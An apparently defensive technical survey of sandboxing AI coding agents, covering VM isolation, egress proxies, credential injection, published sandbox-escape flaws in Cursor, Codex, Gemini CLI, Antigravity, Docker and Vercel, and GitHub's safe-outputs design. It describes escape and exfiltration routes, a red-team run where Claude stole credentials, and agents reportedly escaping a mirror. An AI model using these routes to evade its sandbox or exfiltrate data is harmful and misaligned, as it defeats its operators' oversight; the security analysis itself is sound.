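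Cowork's users often can't judge whether an agent's action is safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that would never depend on their judgement. It put the agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer, with access to a folder the user chooses and to Claude's settings folder. A folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. In the first version, the agent's loop also ran inside the virtual machine, and no process outside had the authority to grant an exception. Six mechanisms isolate the virtual machine. Two of them are enforced from outside its kernel and would still work if the agent gained full control of the guest system.

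Under that design, whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude could not help diagnose the fault. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and kept code execution inside the virtual machine. It says the change had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses the code can reach. That reasoning holds for code running in the virtual machine, but not for local tool servers, programs that give the agent extra abilities, which Anthropic also moved to the host. The virtual machine doesn't contain these servers, so administrators must decide which ones to trust.

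Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, describes prototype tools that run every command from an existing agent in a separate Linux sandbox, while the agent itself runs as usual outside it. OpenAI also recommends this arrangement. The tools work with Claude Code, Codex and an agent called Pi, and the sandbox can reach only the folders and network addresses that the user allows.

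An outside loop is compatible with treating the model as untrusted, as long as nothing the model writes can switch off the sandbox. One way to ensure this is to make the limits last as long as the process they apply to, as nono does, according to Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026). SideKernel is more flexible. It lets an agent ask for a file from outside its shared folder, but the user has to approve the request in a Mac dialog that code in the sandbox can't operate.

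### What the approval figures measure

Claude Code originally had no sandbox and asked for approval before every file edit, shell command and network connection. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as the requests accumulated. In response, it added a sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use.

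The 93% figure can't show on its own that approval doesn't work, although people often cite it as evidence. If nearly all of the commands were harmless, a careful user would have approved at least as many. The relevant figure would be the miss rate, the share of harmful requests that users let through, which Anthropic doesn't report. The decline in attention over time is better evidence, though Anthropic gives no number for it.

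The 84% figure, like Cursor's 40%, measures the reduction in interruptions, not the harm prevented. A sandbox that permitted everything would eliminate interruptions without preventing any harm. People may read the remaining prompts more carefully when there are fewer, but neither company has reported testing this.

Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have stopped judging individual steps and started watching for signs that the work is going wrong. Anthropic doubts this will keep working as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once. It now also offers an automated check that catches roughly 83% of overeager behaviour before it happens. The check misses the other 17%, which is a reason to keep the sandbox on even when a model approves the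 actions.

### Blind spots and unused sandboxes

Strong isolation can make an agent harder to monitor. Many companies install security software on employees' computers to look for suspicious programs and files. When Anthropic offered Cowork to such companies, their security teams asked why this software could not inspect what Claude was doing. Claude runs inside a virtual machine, which appears to software on the host as a single opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards but concedes that this does not replace live monitoring. A company that runs agents in virtual machines should therefore also monitor inside them and send the records somewhere the agent can't alter them.

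The other problem is that many developers don't use a sandbox. Of the 68 users of coding agents in Prasakis's survey, 26 (38%) were using one, seven had stopped and 35 had never used one. He recruited respondents through his professional network, a startup community in Zurich and Georgia Tech, and a third of them worked in cybersecurity. He regards the results as an informal signal and thinks real adoption is probably much lower.

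The survey may also undercount sandboxed users. Seven of the 35 respondents who said they had never used a sandbox considered the one built into their coding agent sufficient. If all seven had it running, the share of sandboxed users would rise to 49%. But Claude Code, which 87% of respondents used, leaves its sandbox off by default, so some of the seven may have had less protection than they thought.

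Slowness doesn't appear to be what keeps developers from using sandboxes. Of the 33 current and former sandbox users, only four complained that their sandbox was slow, while eight had trouble with networking and eight had to set up their tools from scratch. Of the 35 developers who had never used a sandbox, 21 said they had never considered it. A sandbox that is on by default, as it is in Zed, would probably help these developers more than one that starts a few hundred milliseconds sooner.

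## Controlling network access and keeping credentials away

An agent fixing a failing Python test can work without a network connection if the harness has already installed everything the tests need. Other tasks require outbound network access (egress) to install a missing package, read documentation or call an outside service. Any route that carries these requests can also carry private data. NVIDIA treats egress control as mandatory because it stops an attacker from extracting data or taking remote control of the machine, unless the attacker finds another flaw to exploit.

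### One request on its way out

Suppose the agent runs an installer to fetch a package from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. In Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, the installer has no direct network access and must connect through a proxy, a program that runs outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic, the proxy first checks the registry's domain name against its lists of allowed and denied domains. If the name is allowed, the proxy looks up its IP addresses and refuses the connection if they are all local, such as the address of the user's own machine. Otherwise, it connects and, by default, relays encrypted traffic in both directions without decrypting it.

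Vercel, a cloud company, puts a firewall outside the microVM that runs the agent's code. Tuttle (2026) explains in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that the host redirects all outgoing TCP connections and name lookups through this firewall, so programs need no special settings. When a program opens a connection using TLS, the encryption most websites use, it first sends the site's name unencrypted. The firewall reads that name and checks both the name and the IP address. For selected sites, it can also decrypt a request, inspect it and encrypt it again before sending it on.

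| Stage | What a proxy or firewall can check | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | Whether the site is on the allowlist | What the agent will send there |
| Connection | The numerical address, and whether it is on a private network | Which of several sites sharing that address will answer |
| Start of encryption | The site name that the program announces | Whether that site will receive the request |
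| Decrypted request | The page, the type of request, the credential and the content | Whether the user would want it sent |
| After delivery | Nothing | What the receiving server does with the data |

The announced name is weak evidence of where traffic is going because code inside the sandbox supplies it. Anthropic and Docker warn that code may be able to get past a filter by naming an allowed site while sending traffic elsewhere. For users who need a stronger guarantee, Anthropic recommends a proxy that decrypts traffic.

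Name lookups can leak data from a sandbox, and they are easy to overlook because they seem harmless. *Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026) reports that data could still leave Amazon's AgentCore sandbox through lookups in its network isolation mode. NVIDIA recommends sending lookups only to designated, trusted servers, and Vercel's firewall applies the same domain rules to lookups as to connections.

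A proxy also can't check traffic that never reaches it, such as requests from Claude Code's built-in web-fetching tool, which runs outside the sandbox.

### Using a service without holding its key

Many services identify a customer by an API key, a secret string that a program includes in each request. If the key is in a file or an environment variable in the sandbox, every program there can read it. Anyone who gets a copy can use it from anywhere, even after the sandbox has shut down.

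Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a meaningless placeholder in place of a real key. When a program sends a request containing the placeholder, the proxy decrypts the request, replaces the placeholder with the key, and re-encrypts the request before forwarding it. A stolen placeholder is useless elsewhere. If someone forgets to turn on decryption, the service receives the placeholder and rejects the request, but the key is not exposed.

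The proxy also needs rules for where it may send the real key. In Claude Code, the user can list permitted sites for each key. Without a list, the proxy inserts the key into requests to any allowed site. Claude Code ignores these settings when they come from a repository's own files, since a stranger may have written them. Vercel's rules can be narrower, permitting only one type of request to one page, so generated code could submit results without being able to read anything else in the same account.

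Even if a key is hidden from an agent, the agent can still make any request that the proxy will add the key to. If the key gives write access to every repository, the agent has that access too. Tuttle therefore recommends least privilege even for keys that never enter the sandbox. NVIDIA recommends starting with no credentials and adding only those the task requires, ideally through a broker that issues short-lived tokens.

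Users may have to protect credential files themselves. Claude Code has no built-in list of which ones to protect, so turning on the sandbox and changing nothing else leaves them readable.

This arrangement also makes the proxy a target. Docker Sandboxes keeps keys outside the sandbox and inserts them in much the same way. Users can install third-party kits, packaged agent configurations that specify where each key should go. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes a flaw that let a kit the user had once approved send the real key to an attacker.

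The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) explains that Docker recorded which sites the user had approved, but its proxy checked only that the user had approved the service. An updated kit could therefore name a different site and have the key sent there without a new prompt, even though the key stayed out of the agent's reach as designed. The log would show only an ordinary permitted connection. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026, and nobody had reported an attack by then.

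### How GitHub and Anthropic divide up credentials

GitHub's Agentic Workflows runs on GitHub Actions, an automation service in which all components normally share one trusted environment. Keys are stored in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the machine can read. GitHub wanted its agents to have no access to secrets, so it put the agent in its own container and used three trusted containers to handle network access and credentials.

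The agent sends its model requests to the API proxy, which holds the model key. To read a GitHub issue, the agent sends a tool call through the firewall to the gateway. The gateway starts each tool server in a separate container and is the only component with access to the servers' credentials. It passes the call to the GitHub tool server, which uses an access token that the agent never receives. Each server's allowlist can, for example, permit reading issues but block deleting a repository. The firewall limits the agent's other web traffic to domains on its own allowlist.

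The firewall logs destinations, the API proxy logs details of model requests, and the gateway logs tool calls. An investigator can combine these logs to reconstruct what an agent did without relying on the agent's account.

GitHub warns against relying on the API proxy to verify who is calling. Any code running in the agent's container may be able to use the model through it, so the proxy protects the key but doesn't restrict model access to the agent. An agent without secrets can still post private code in a public comment, which is one reason GitHub holds back the agent's writes until they pass checks.

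Claude Cowork gives its sandbox, a virtual machine, a token that works only for that session and has fewer permissions than the user. The user's own credentials stay in the host computer's keychain, the operating system's protected store for passwords, and never enter the virtual machine. Anthropic says the token can be revoked independently of the user's credentials. An attacker could steal this token, whereas GitHub's agent has no token to steal. But the stolen token would give the attacker less access than the user's full login, and that access would be easier to cut off.

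### The theft that a user requested

In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee with what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague to run a ready-made prompt. Most of the prompt read like routine task instructions, but one setup step was to steal the employee's cloud credentials. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs.

The employee had entered the instruction, so a classifier looking for a mismatch with the user's request would have had nothing to flag. Reading credentials and contacting a server are also normal steps in setting up cloud software. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

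Claude reliably followed the prompt in twenty-five runs, and the model-level defences contributed almost nothing against it. The runs don't measure how often other prompts would work or how many employees would be fooled.

Two limits would have prevented the theft, one on outbound network access and one on which files the agent can read. Claude Code's sandbox applies only the first by default. It starts with no sites allowed, but in an interactive session it may prompt the user to approve a new one, and this user already believed the task was legitimate. A strict allowlist would refuse unlisted sites without prompting the user. Blocking access to the credentials folder is safer still, because the agent then can't read the credentials and send them.

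The prompt was still dangerous after the exercise. When the team shared it on Anthropic's internal Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### Data leaving through an approved address

Egress limits can also fail when the destination is on the allowlist. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, demonstrated this with a folder of confidential property documents. Instructions hidden in another document led Claude to upload a file from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account, and Cowork never asked the user for approval.

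Cowork blocked almost all other sites, but it had to allow Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude, because Cowork can't work without that service. The proxy let the file through because the destination was on the list of allowed sites. It didn't check whose account the request was for.

PromptArmor used the smaller model Claude Haiku for this demonstration. It got a similar result in another test with Claude Opus 4.5, which is better at resisting injections. The researcher Johann Rehberger had found the underlying weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed. PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged his report but did not fix the problem.

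Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", which gives the agent every function it can reach at that address. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but allowing its API had also allowed uploads to anyone's Anthropic account. For each entry, an engineer needs to know what the agent can store, publish or forward there, and under whose account. Anthropic and Docker both give GitHub's website as an example of a domain that is too broad, since data can leave through it.

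To fix the flaw, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to its API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects a request with an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that would make the receiving server fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its API servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. This placement makes the check depend on the guest system staying intact. The proxy also covers only Anthropic's API, so any other address on the allowlist needs its own rules.

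Even a proxy that checks accounts can't control what an approved server does with the data it receives. In October 2026, the security startup AIR disclosed a flaw of this kind in Vercel Sandbox. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that an approved server could pass the sandbox's data to an unapproved one. The filter controlled which servers the sandbox could contact, on the assumption that this also controlled where its data could go. AIR's co-founder said Vercel had asked for time to find a patch because it was not yet clear how to make one. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment.

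Two months earlier, Tuttle had written on Vercel's site that untrusted code needs only "one network path that the security model failed to account for". Anthropic draws a related lesson from Cowork, where the established isolation software worked but the company's custom proxy failed. The Docker and Vercel flaws were also in the network controls, while the microVMs worked as intended. Teams can't avoid some custom work on these controls, because only they know which services and accounts an agent should use. They should expect to test the proxy more than the virtual machine.

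### Getting packages and documentation

Blocking all outgoing connections closes these routes but makes some coding work impossible. Vercel offers a mode that does this, blocking even DNS lookups. An agent in that mode can edit files and run tests, but it can't install a missing package or look up how a library has changed since the model was trained.

A less restrictive option is to open the network only when the task needs it. Vercel lets the operator change the rules while the sandbox is running, so the sandbox can download dependencies during setup and lose access before any untrusted code runs. This works well if somebody knows the dependencies in advance, but the agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues studied suggest that a single setup phase won't be enough for some tasks.

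A package mirror, an internal service that supplies copies of public packages, can serve these later requests. OpenAI used one in its research sandboxes to limit direct contact with outside sites and make installation more reliable. Agents reached the internet through this mirror before the attack on Hugging Face, and many workloads shared one credential for it.

After the July crash, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the kinds of requests that agents could make. Agents then got out again through a separate, previously unknown vulnerability in the same service. Patching known flaws was not enough while the service still had its own route to the internet. A safer mirror would hold only packages that the trusted side had already downloaded, accept no files from agents and have no internet connection. The agent would have to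 wait whenever it needed a package that nobody had added.

Narrow allowlists are more flexible. GitHub offers ready-made bundles for each programming language, such as a Python bundle that covers the PyPI and Conda registries. Its strict mode rejects wildcard entries, which would allow many sites at once. But public registries accept uploads as well as downloads, and Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package through one.

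Limiting the type of request reduces this risk. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026) describes a "limited" mode for reading documentation, in which Codex's proxy refuses requests that submit, change or delete data, even at allowed sites. This suits documentation but doesn't protect completely, because even a request to read a page sends some information to the site, and the page may contain a prompt injection.

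An allowlist can also be temporary. In Claude Code's auto mode, Claude lists the extra sites each command needs, a separate model reviews them together with the command, and access ends when the command does. This is convenient, but it lets one model approve another's network access. Administrators can lock the allowlist so that Claude Code refuses all requests for extra sites.

For an untrusted model, the best default is to block all network access after setup. If the agent will need more packages while it works, a read-only mirror with no internet connection lets it download the packages stored there and do nothing else over the network. An allowlist of live sites lets the agent use any function those sites offer, so it makes most sense for tasks that depend on current documentation or an outside service.

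Any of these arrangements can fail if the team exempts tools that don't work with it. For example, most database drivers ignore Claude Code's proxy settings, so they can't connect even to an allowed site. Anthropic suggests running the affected command outside the sandbox, where it has the user's full access to files and the network.

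## Files the agent writes that trusted tools later run

An agent's code can also run outside the sandbox even when nobody has exempted anything. A coding agent has to write to the project it is working on, and some of the programmer's other tools run code they find there.

### From a permitted write to a program on the host

Many Python projects contain a virtual environment, a folder that holds the project's own Python interpreter and packages. Cursor's sandbox on Macs let the agent change files in that folder because the folder was part of the workspace. The editor's Python extension ran outside the sandbox and automatically started the interpreter in that folder. If the agent had altered the interpreter, the extension would run the agent's program with all the programmer's permissions, according to *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database. Cursor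 fixed the flaw in version 3.1.2.

The failure occurs when an agent writes a file and a program outside the sandbox reads and acts on it with rights the agent doesn't have. This breaks no sandbox rule, because the sandbox lets the agent write inside the workspace and doesn't cover extensions that the programmer's editor starts. Lisichkin (2026), in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, traces the flaw to Cursor treating everything in the workspace as inert.

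Hours or days can pass between the write and its effect. An editor may start a task when the programmer next opens the project, and a build script may not run until a colleague builds the software. The agent's log shows an ordinary file edit, and any record of the later event shows a familiar tool starting.

### Pillar Security's seven findings

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reports seven flaws in four products: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The three researchers work for Pillar Security, which sold software for monitoring coding agents on programmers' computers and promoted it in the same report. This commercial interest is a reason for caution about Pillar's ranking of the danger and its preferred remedy, but it gives little reason to doubt the flaws themselves, since the vendors fixed most of them and accepted others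 as valid.

Several also have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. These entries usually include a severity score from 0 to 10. GitHub supplied the scores for the Cursor entries in the table, and the National Vulnerability Database had not added its own.

| Product | What the design assumed | Fix | Severity judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | macOS features missing from a list of blocked ones were harmless | None reported by July 2026 | Valid, but downgraded as difficult to exploit |
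| Antigravity | Editor settings missing from a blocklist were harmless | None reported by July 2026 | Valid, but downgraded as difficult to exploit |
| Cursor | Another product's settings format needed no special protection | Version 3.0.0 | High, 8.5 |
| Cursor | Files in a virtual environment were inert | Version 3.1.2 | High, 7.7 |
| Cursor | Git always keeps its settings under the same name | Version 3.0.0 | CVE entry pending in July 2026 |
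| Codex | Certain Git commands only read, whatever their options | Version 0.95.0 | High, 8.6 |
| Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Limits on the agent's processes also limited what a local service would do for it | Cursor 3.0.0 | Cursor: high, 7.7. OpenAI: informational. Gemini CLI: documented behaviour |

All seven could make a program of the agent's choosing run outside the sandbox with the programmer's rights. Cohen and colleagues sort the causes into four classes.

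**Incomplete denylists.** On Macs, Antigravity's sandbox allowed every operation that its rules did not forbid, and the rules left open some system features that could run programs outside the sandbox. Lisichkin (2026) points out in *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt* that almost every coding agent on a Mac relies on the same underlying mechanism, so the weakness was in Google's choice of default. The remedy is to deny every operation that the rules do not explicitly allow. Cohen and colleagues add that an agent makes a poor denylist worse because it can keep trying new combinations of whatever the list left out.

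Four of the seven findings involve project settings that act as code. Programmers have long kept build, test and launch instructions in the project itself, and their tools run those instructions.

Antigravity already blocked its agent from writing to Git's folder and several sensitive editor settings, but not to one kind of settings file that can make the editor start a program. Lisichkin (2026), in *A time bomb in .vscode*, argues that adding this file to the blocklist would repeat the approach that had just failed, because there will be another file that nobody listed.

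Cursor's vulnerability came from its support for hooks, which are commands that run automatically, in the format that Claude Code uses. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026), Cursor could run these hooks without dedicated approval, even from a file the agent had created. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, suspects that designers treat support for another product's format as harmless and concentrate their protections on their own product's settings.

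The third Cursor flaw in this class involved Git, which can start helper programs named in a repository's settings. Cursor protected the usual settings file, but Git lets a repository keep its settings elsewhere. Cohen writes in *Git directories do not have to be called .git* (2026) that Cursor was "protecting a filename instead of the thing the filename represented". This was Cursor's second problem with Git settings in a few months. Versions before 2.5 had protected them improperly (MITRE, *CVE-2026-26268*, 2026).

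**Commands trusted by name.** Codex ran a list of supposedly harmless commands outside the sandbox and without approval. The list included several Git commands that can write files or start other programs when given certain options, but Codex checked only the commands' names. *GitPwned* (Fogel, 2026) showed that an agent could use this to change a repository's settings so that the agent's program ran when the programmer later displayed the agent's changes in Git.

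OpenAI released a fix on 4 February 2026, four weeks after Fogel's report, and paid a bounty. Codex now inspects the options and any settings they override, and asks for approval unless the command only reads, according to *WS-2026-0013* (2026), an entry in Mend.io's vulnerability database. Fogel also recalls an earlier escape, in which Codex used a working folder chosen by the model to decide where the model could write. Both times, trusted software based a security decision on text from the model without checking enough of it.

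**Privileged local services.** Docker Desktop runs a background service with wide access to the computer so that programmers can start containers. Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI all deny access by default, so they had avoided Antigravity's mistake, but their rules covered the agent's own processes and not the Docker service. *One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) demonstrated that an agent that could contact the service could gain access to the programmer's whole home folder.

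Lisichkin reported much the same finding to three teams, which responded differently. Cursor rated it high and fixed it, and NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026) lists its score as 7.7. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but declined to request a CVE entry because, it said, Codex blocks connections to such services unless the user's settings allow them. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already explained the risk. By Lisichkin's account, only Cursor shipped a fix, although Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* describes the problem as resolved.

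Before Pillar, *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, April 2026) reported that agents in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI could write settings that take effect outside the sandbox. The researchers work for Cymulate, which sells simulated attacks for testing a company's defences. On Linux, Claude Code made one of its project settings files read-only, but only if the file existed when the sandbox started. Most projects don't have that file, so the agent could usually create it, and Claude Code would apply its settings in a later session. Anthropic fixed this within 16 days, and the CVE entry has a score of 7.7.

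In Gemini CLI, the container could write to the user's personal settings folder, which affects every project the user opens. Google acknowledged the report but had not reached a decision after 90 days. OpenAI closed the Codex report as informational.

### Settings that take effect before the user agrees

Many coding tools prompt the user to confirm that they trust a folder before starting work in it. This doesn't protect the user if the tool has already acted on the folder's contents.

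Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of this problem in Claude Code. In the most direct case, a programmer downloads a repository to review a proposed change, and the repository includes a settings file with a hook. Claude Code read project settings while starting up, so the hook ran before the user was asked whether to trust the project. In the other two cases, Claude Code also processed input too early. Each time, Anthropic fixed the problem by postponing both reading and running the project's settings until the user accepts. It now advises developers to treat opening a project, loading its settings and listening for local connections like handling a request from the internet.

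Cursor's command-line agent had a similar flaw in a feature that gives the agent a separate working copy of the repository. When Cursor created the copy, it ran setup commands from a file in the repository without first asking whether the user trusted the repository. Manifold Security reported this on 20 July 2026, and three days later Cursor changed the agent to ask before running the setup. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* explains that the setup commands also ran with the sandbox off, even if the user had turned it on. Manifold said in August that they still ran outside the sandbox. Cursor had fixed a closely related flaw in 2025, five months before it released the working-copy feature.

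On Windows, the danger can come from a program file rather than a settings file. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), Cursor 3.2.16 looked for Git in the project folder and ran a program there that had the right name. It did this at startup and at regular intervals afterwards, without any action from the user. The flaw has a severity score of 8.7. Kalendarov and colleagues found the same flaw in how Gemini CLI looked for the software that creates its sandbox.

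Asking at the right moment solves the problem of a stranger's repository, but it protects less against the agent, because the user's answer covers only the folder's contents at that time and the agent may add a hook an hour later. Cohen therefore wants separate approval for any hook that comes from the workspace, with a prompt that names the command and the file that supplied it. A tool could also prompt the user again whenever such a file changes, but frequent prompts would bring back the fatigue that sandboxes were meant to relieve.

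### Whether these flaws are hard to exploit

Google downgraded the two Antigravity findings because an attacker would need social engineering or a developer who trusts a repository containing a hidden instruction. It patched neither, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Cursor gave a similar reason for closing Manifold's report as having no security impact, even though it had fixed part of the problem. OpenAI told Kalendarov and colleagues that prompt injection was out of scope and that changes to the settings needed the user's approval. The researchers replied that no approval prompt appeared if the settings folder did not yet exist.

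Vendors with many flaws to fix can reasonably rank one that depends on the victim opening a hostile project below one that any stranger can exploit over a network. Many of the demonstrations also told the agent directly to write the file. They prove that the path exists, but they don't show how often a hidden instruction would succeed, and none of them shows a model taking the path unprompted. When MITRE published its entry on Cursor's Git settings in February, the accompanying assessment listed no known exploitation.

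It is also hard to say what counts as a flaw in a product built to run commands. Plaskett (2026) reviewed Claude Code, Cursor and Codex for the security company NCC Group in *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*. He found it hard to tell which attacks the vendors regarded as part of the design and which they would take responsibility for fixing.

Pillar and Manifold both reply that working on other people's repositories is normal use. That seems right for a tool whose users download strangers' code every day, so the precondition is easier to meet than "difficult" suggests.

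OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) gives the February flaw in Cursor a score of 8.1, assuming that the attack is complex and the attacker already has high privileges. Intruder, another vulnerability tracker, gives the same flaw 9.9, assuming low complexity and low privileges. Both scores are based on the same damage, so the difference between a high and a critical rating comes entirely from assumptions about the attack's complexity and the privileges it requires.

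An untrusted model writes the files itself, so an attack needs no poisoned repository or persuaded developer. An engineer who designs for such a model should therefore ignore any reduction in severity that reflects the difficulty of delivering an instruction. Severity should instead depend on whether the sandbox lets the agent write the file and whether a trusted tool will act on it during ordinary work. Antigravity's settings flaw is serious by that test, since reopening a project is ordinary work.

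The same reasoning applies when a model declines to carry out an attack. The team that first reviewed Fogel's report for OpenAI could not reproduce the flaw, because the model refused the injected instruction. Fogel explained that the model might comply on another attempt, and that nothing else in Codex would then stop the attack.

Some preconditions still apply if we assume the model is hostile. OpenAI's argument about Docker concerns the state of the computer. If Codex blocks the connection by default, it blocks a hostile model as well as a manipulated one. OpenAI's informational rating is therefore easier to defend than Google's downgrade, at least for users who have not allowed the connection.

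Another flaw in Codex let it run a helper program named in a repository's local Git settings, outside the sandbox and without approval. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-19592* gives the flaw a score of 7.3 and notes that an ordinary Git download does not include those settings, which reduces the risk from strangers who publish repositories. When an agent works in a repository already on the computer, safety depends on whether the agent can write to those settings.

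### Protecting the files and the tools that read them

The obvious defence is to stop the agent from writing settings that can start programs. The published flaws show that this protection must cover the settings wherever the tool keeps them, including formats borrowed from other products and files that don't exist yet. Kalendarov and colleagues suggest making the whole settings folder read-only, or creating empty settings files in advance so that they can be protected.

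Lisichkin considers even a strict allowlist of writable files incomplete, because it controls only what the agent writes and doesn't change the tools that later run those files. An allowlist is still worth having, since it would have prevented several of these flaws. But it can't cover everything, because an agent fixing tests must be able to write tests, which the programmer will eventually run.

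The other half of the defence is to change the tools that read the files. Cohen recommends running hooks under the same sandbox and approval rules as the agent's own commands, so that a hook written by the agent can do only what the agent could have done directly. For Git, he proposes that editors switch off helper programs during automatic scans and leave newly discovered repositories alone until the user confirms them. This approach handles unknown settings files better than a blocklist does. However, somebody must find every tool that reacts to the workspace, and a programmer can add another by installing an editor extension with one click.

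The sandbox should refuse access to local services by default, just as it should for files and network addresses. If an agent's task involves containers, the operator can give it a Docker service inside its own virtual machine, where the service has no special access to the host. An agent connected to the programmer's own Docker service can reach everything that service can.

Cohen and colleagues also want a record of whether each file came from the user, the original repository or the agent. With it, an editor could treat the user's own settings normally and hold back the agent's. Security staff could also get an alert when a trusted tool runs something the agent wrote, without having to know in advance which tools or file names are dangerous. Pillar's product was built to do this, but the report gives no figures for how well it works.

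The idea is still sound if the record is complete. A harness can log its own edits, but not every file that a test or build script writes, so the record should come from the file system or from comparing the workspace with a snapshot taken before the task. It also has to be stored where the agent can't change it.

### Working on a copy

All these defences are harder to apply when the agent and the programmer share a folder. In Docker Sandboxes, the agent's changes appear on the programmer's computer immediately by default, so an editor that watches the folder can act on them before anyone reviews them. If the agent works on a separate copy that the programmer's tools don't open, its files have no effect on the host until somebody transfers them.

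The copy has to be fully separate. Docker Sandboxes can put the agent's work on its own Git branch, but Docker's *Workspace trust* warns that this is a convenience and adds no security, because the agent can still write to the full repository.

Docker advises users to review the files an agent has changed as they would a pull request from an untrusted contributor. They should do this before they commit, build or open the project in an editor, since any of these actions can run code. Docker singles out Git hooks, build files, editor tasks, scripts and the instructions for automated build servers. Those servers often hold their own credentials, so a harmful instruction can do damage well beyond one programmer's computer.

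An agent with write access to a shared repository folder can add Git hooks directly, which a stranger's pull request can't do because Git doesn't send hooks or local settings along with a change. Hooks are stored in the repository's `.git` folder, and Docker warns that they don't appear in a diff, so a reviewer who reads only the diff won't see them.

Moving the agent's work through Git into a clean repository leaves these hidden files behind. The reviewer can then inspect the changes using trusted Git settings, which also prevents the kind of attack Fogel found. The transfer still includes build files, tests and scripts, because they are part of the work. The reviewer can run them first in a fresh sandbox with no credentials and no connection to the host's services.

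## Holding changes back until they have been checked

Moving an agent's work into a clean repository lets a reviewer inspect it safely, but the review is only useful if the agent can't bypass it and make the change itself. GitHub's Agentic Workflows therefore lets the agent only record requests, which GitHub calls safe outputs, and a separate job makes the requested changes.

### From a request to a pull request

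Suppose a team wants an agent to look through its repository each night and propose fixes as pull requests, which are proposed changes that people can review before merging them into the main code. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) sets out what happens:

1. The team writes a workflow file. The settings at the top list which kinds of request the agent may make and how many of each. A compiler turns this into a file that GitHub's automation service can run.
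2. The agent runs in a job with read-only permission. It edits its own copy of the code, then calls a tool to request a pull request with a title and description.
3. A gateway with no access to GitHub's programming interface checks that the request has the right fields and adds it as one line to a file. It returns "success" to the agent, although nothing on GitHub has changed.
4. The agent's job uploads the file as an artifact, a stored output that a later job can download.
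5. A separate job with write permission downloads the artifact. A program in that job, the processor, checks the format and number of requests, cleans up their text, and checks which repository each one targets. It then carries out the requests that passed.

In the May version of the specification, the gateway runs in the same environment as the agent, so a hostile agent might be able to write to the request file directly. GitHub's October version moves the gateway to its own container. In both versions the processor has to repeat the gateway's checks, because only the processor is beyond the agent's reach. The gateway's early check is mainly a convenience that lets a running agent fix problems, for example by shortening an overlong comment.

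A team can also try a workflow in preview mode, in which the processor lists what it would have done but changes nothing.

### No write permission in common

The central rule is that the agent's permissions and the set of write permissions have no element in common. In symbols, for every workflow *w*:

P(*w*) ∩ W = ∅

Here P(*w*) is the set of permissions the agent's job holds, and W is the set of GitHub write permissions, such as those for creating issues, opening pull requests and changing a repository's contents. The symbol ∩ means the set of items that belong to both sets, and ∅ is the empty set.

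GitHub requires that the agent have no write permission while it is running. A script can check this by reading the permissions in the compiled file, without predicting how the model will behave. A rule that allowed write permission but required the agent to use it responsibly would be much harder to check.

The agent must also never have access to the processor's credentials, since a read-only job that found a write token in a log could use it to make changes. The processor's permissions are narrow too, so a job that creates issues can't open pull requests.

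The rule covers only permissions on GitHub. If the firewall lets an agent upload to another service, the agent can change things there without recording a request, so the design still depends on egress limits and credential proxies.

Files that persist between runs give agents another way to bypass the request queue. Agents can keep notes in a cache, and a run that handles a stranger's bug report could leave false information there for a later run on trusted code. GitHub sorts runs into four levels of trust, with runs on reviewed and merged code at the top. A run can read what equally or more trusted runs have saved, but nothing from less trusted ones.

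### Five requests against a limit of three

In describing the threat model, GitHub gives the example of an agent limited to creating three pull requests per run. Suppose the agent requests five.

The gateway records all five, because each has the right format. The processor then groups the requests by type and counts the pull requests itself, without using the agent's own total. It finds five, which is over the limit of three, so it rejects them all. GitHub specifically rules out accepting the first three and dropping the rest, because carrying out part of a batch could leave the repository in an inconsistent state. For instance, the fourth pull request might contain a function that the first three need. The processor rejects the requests before it makes any change of that type, and the error message gives the limit, the number attempted and the title of each rejected request.

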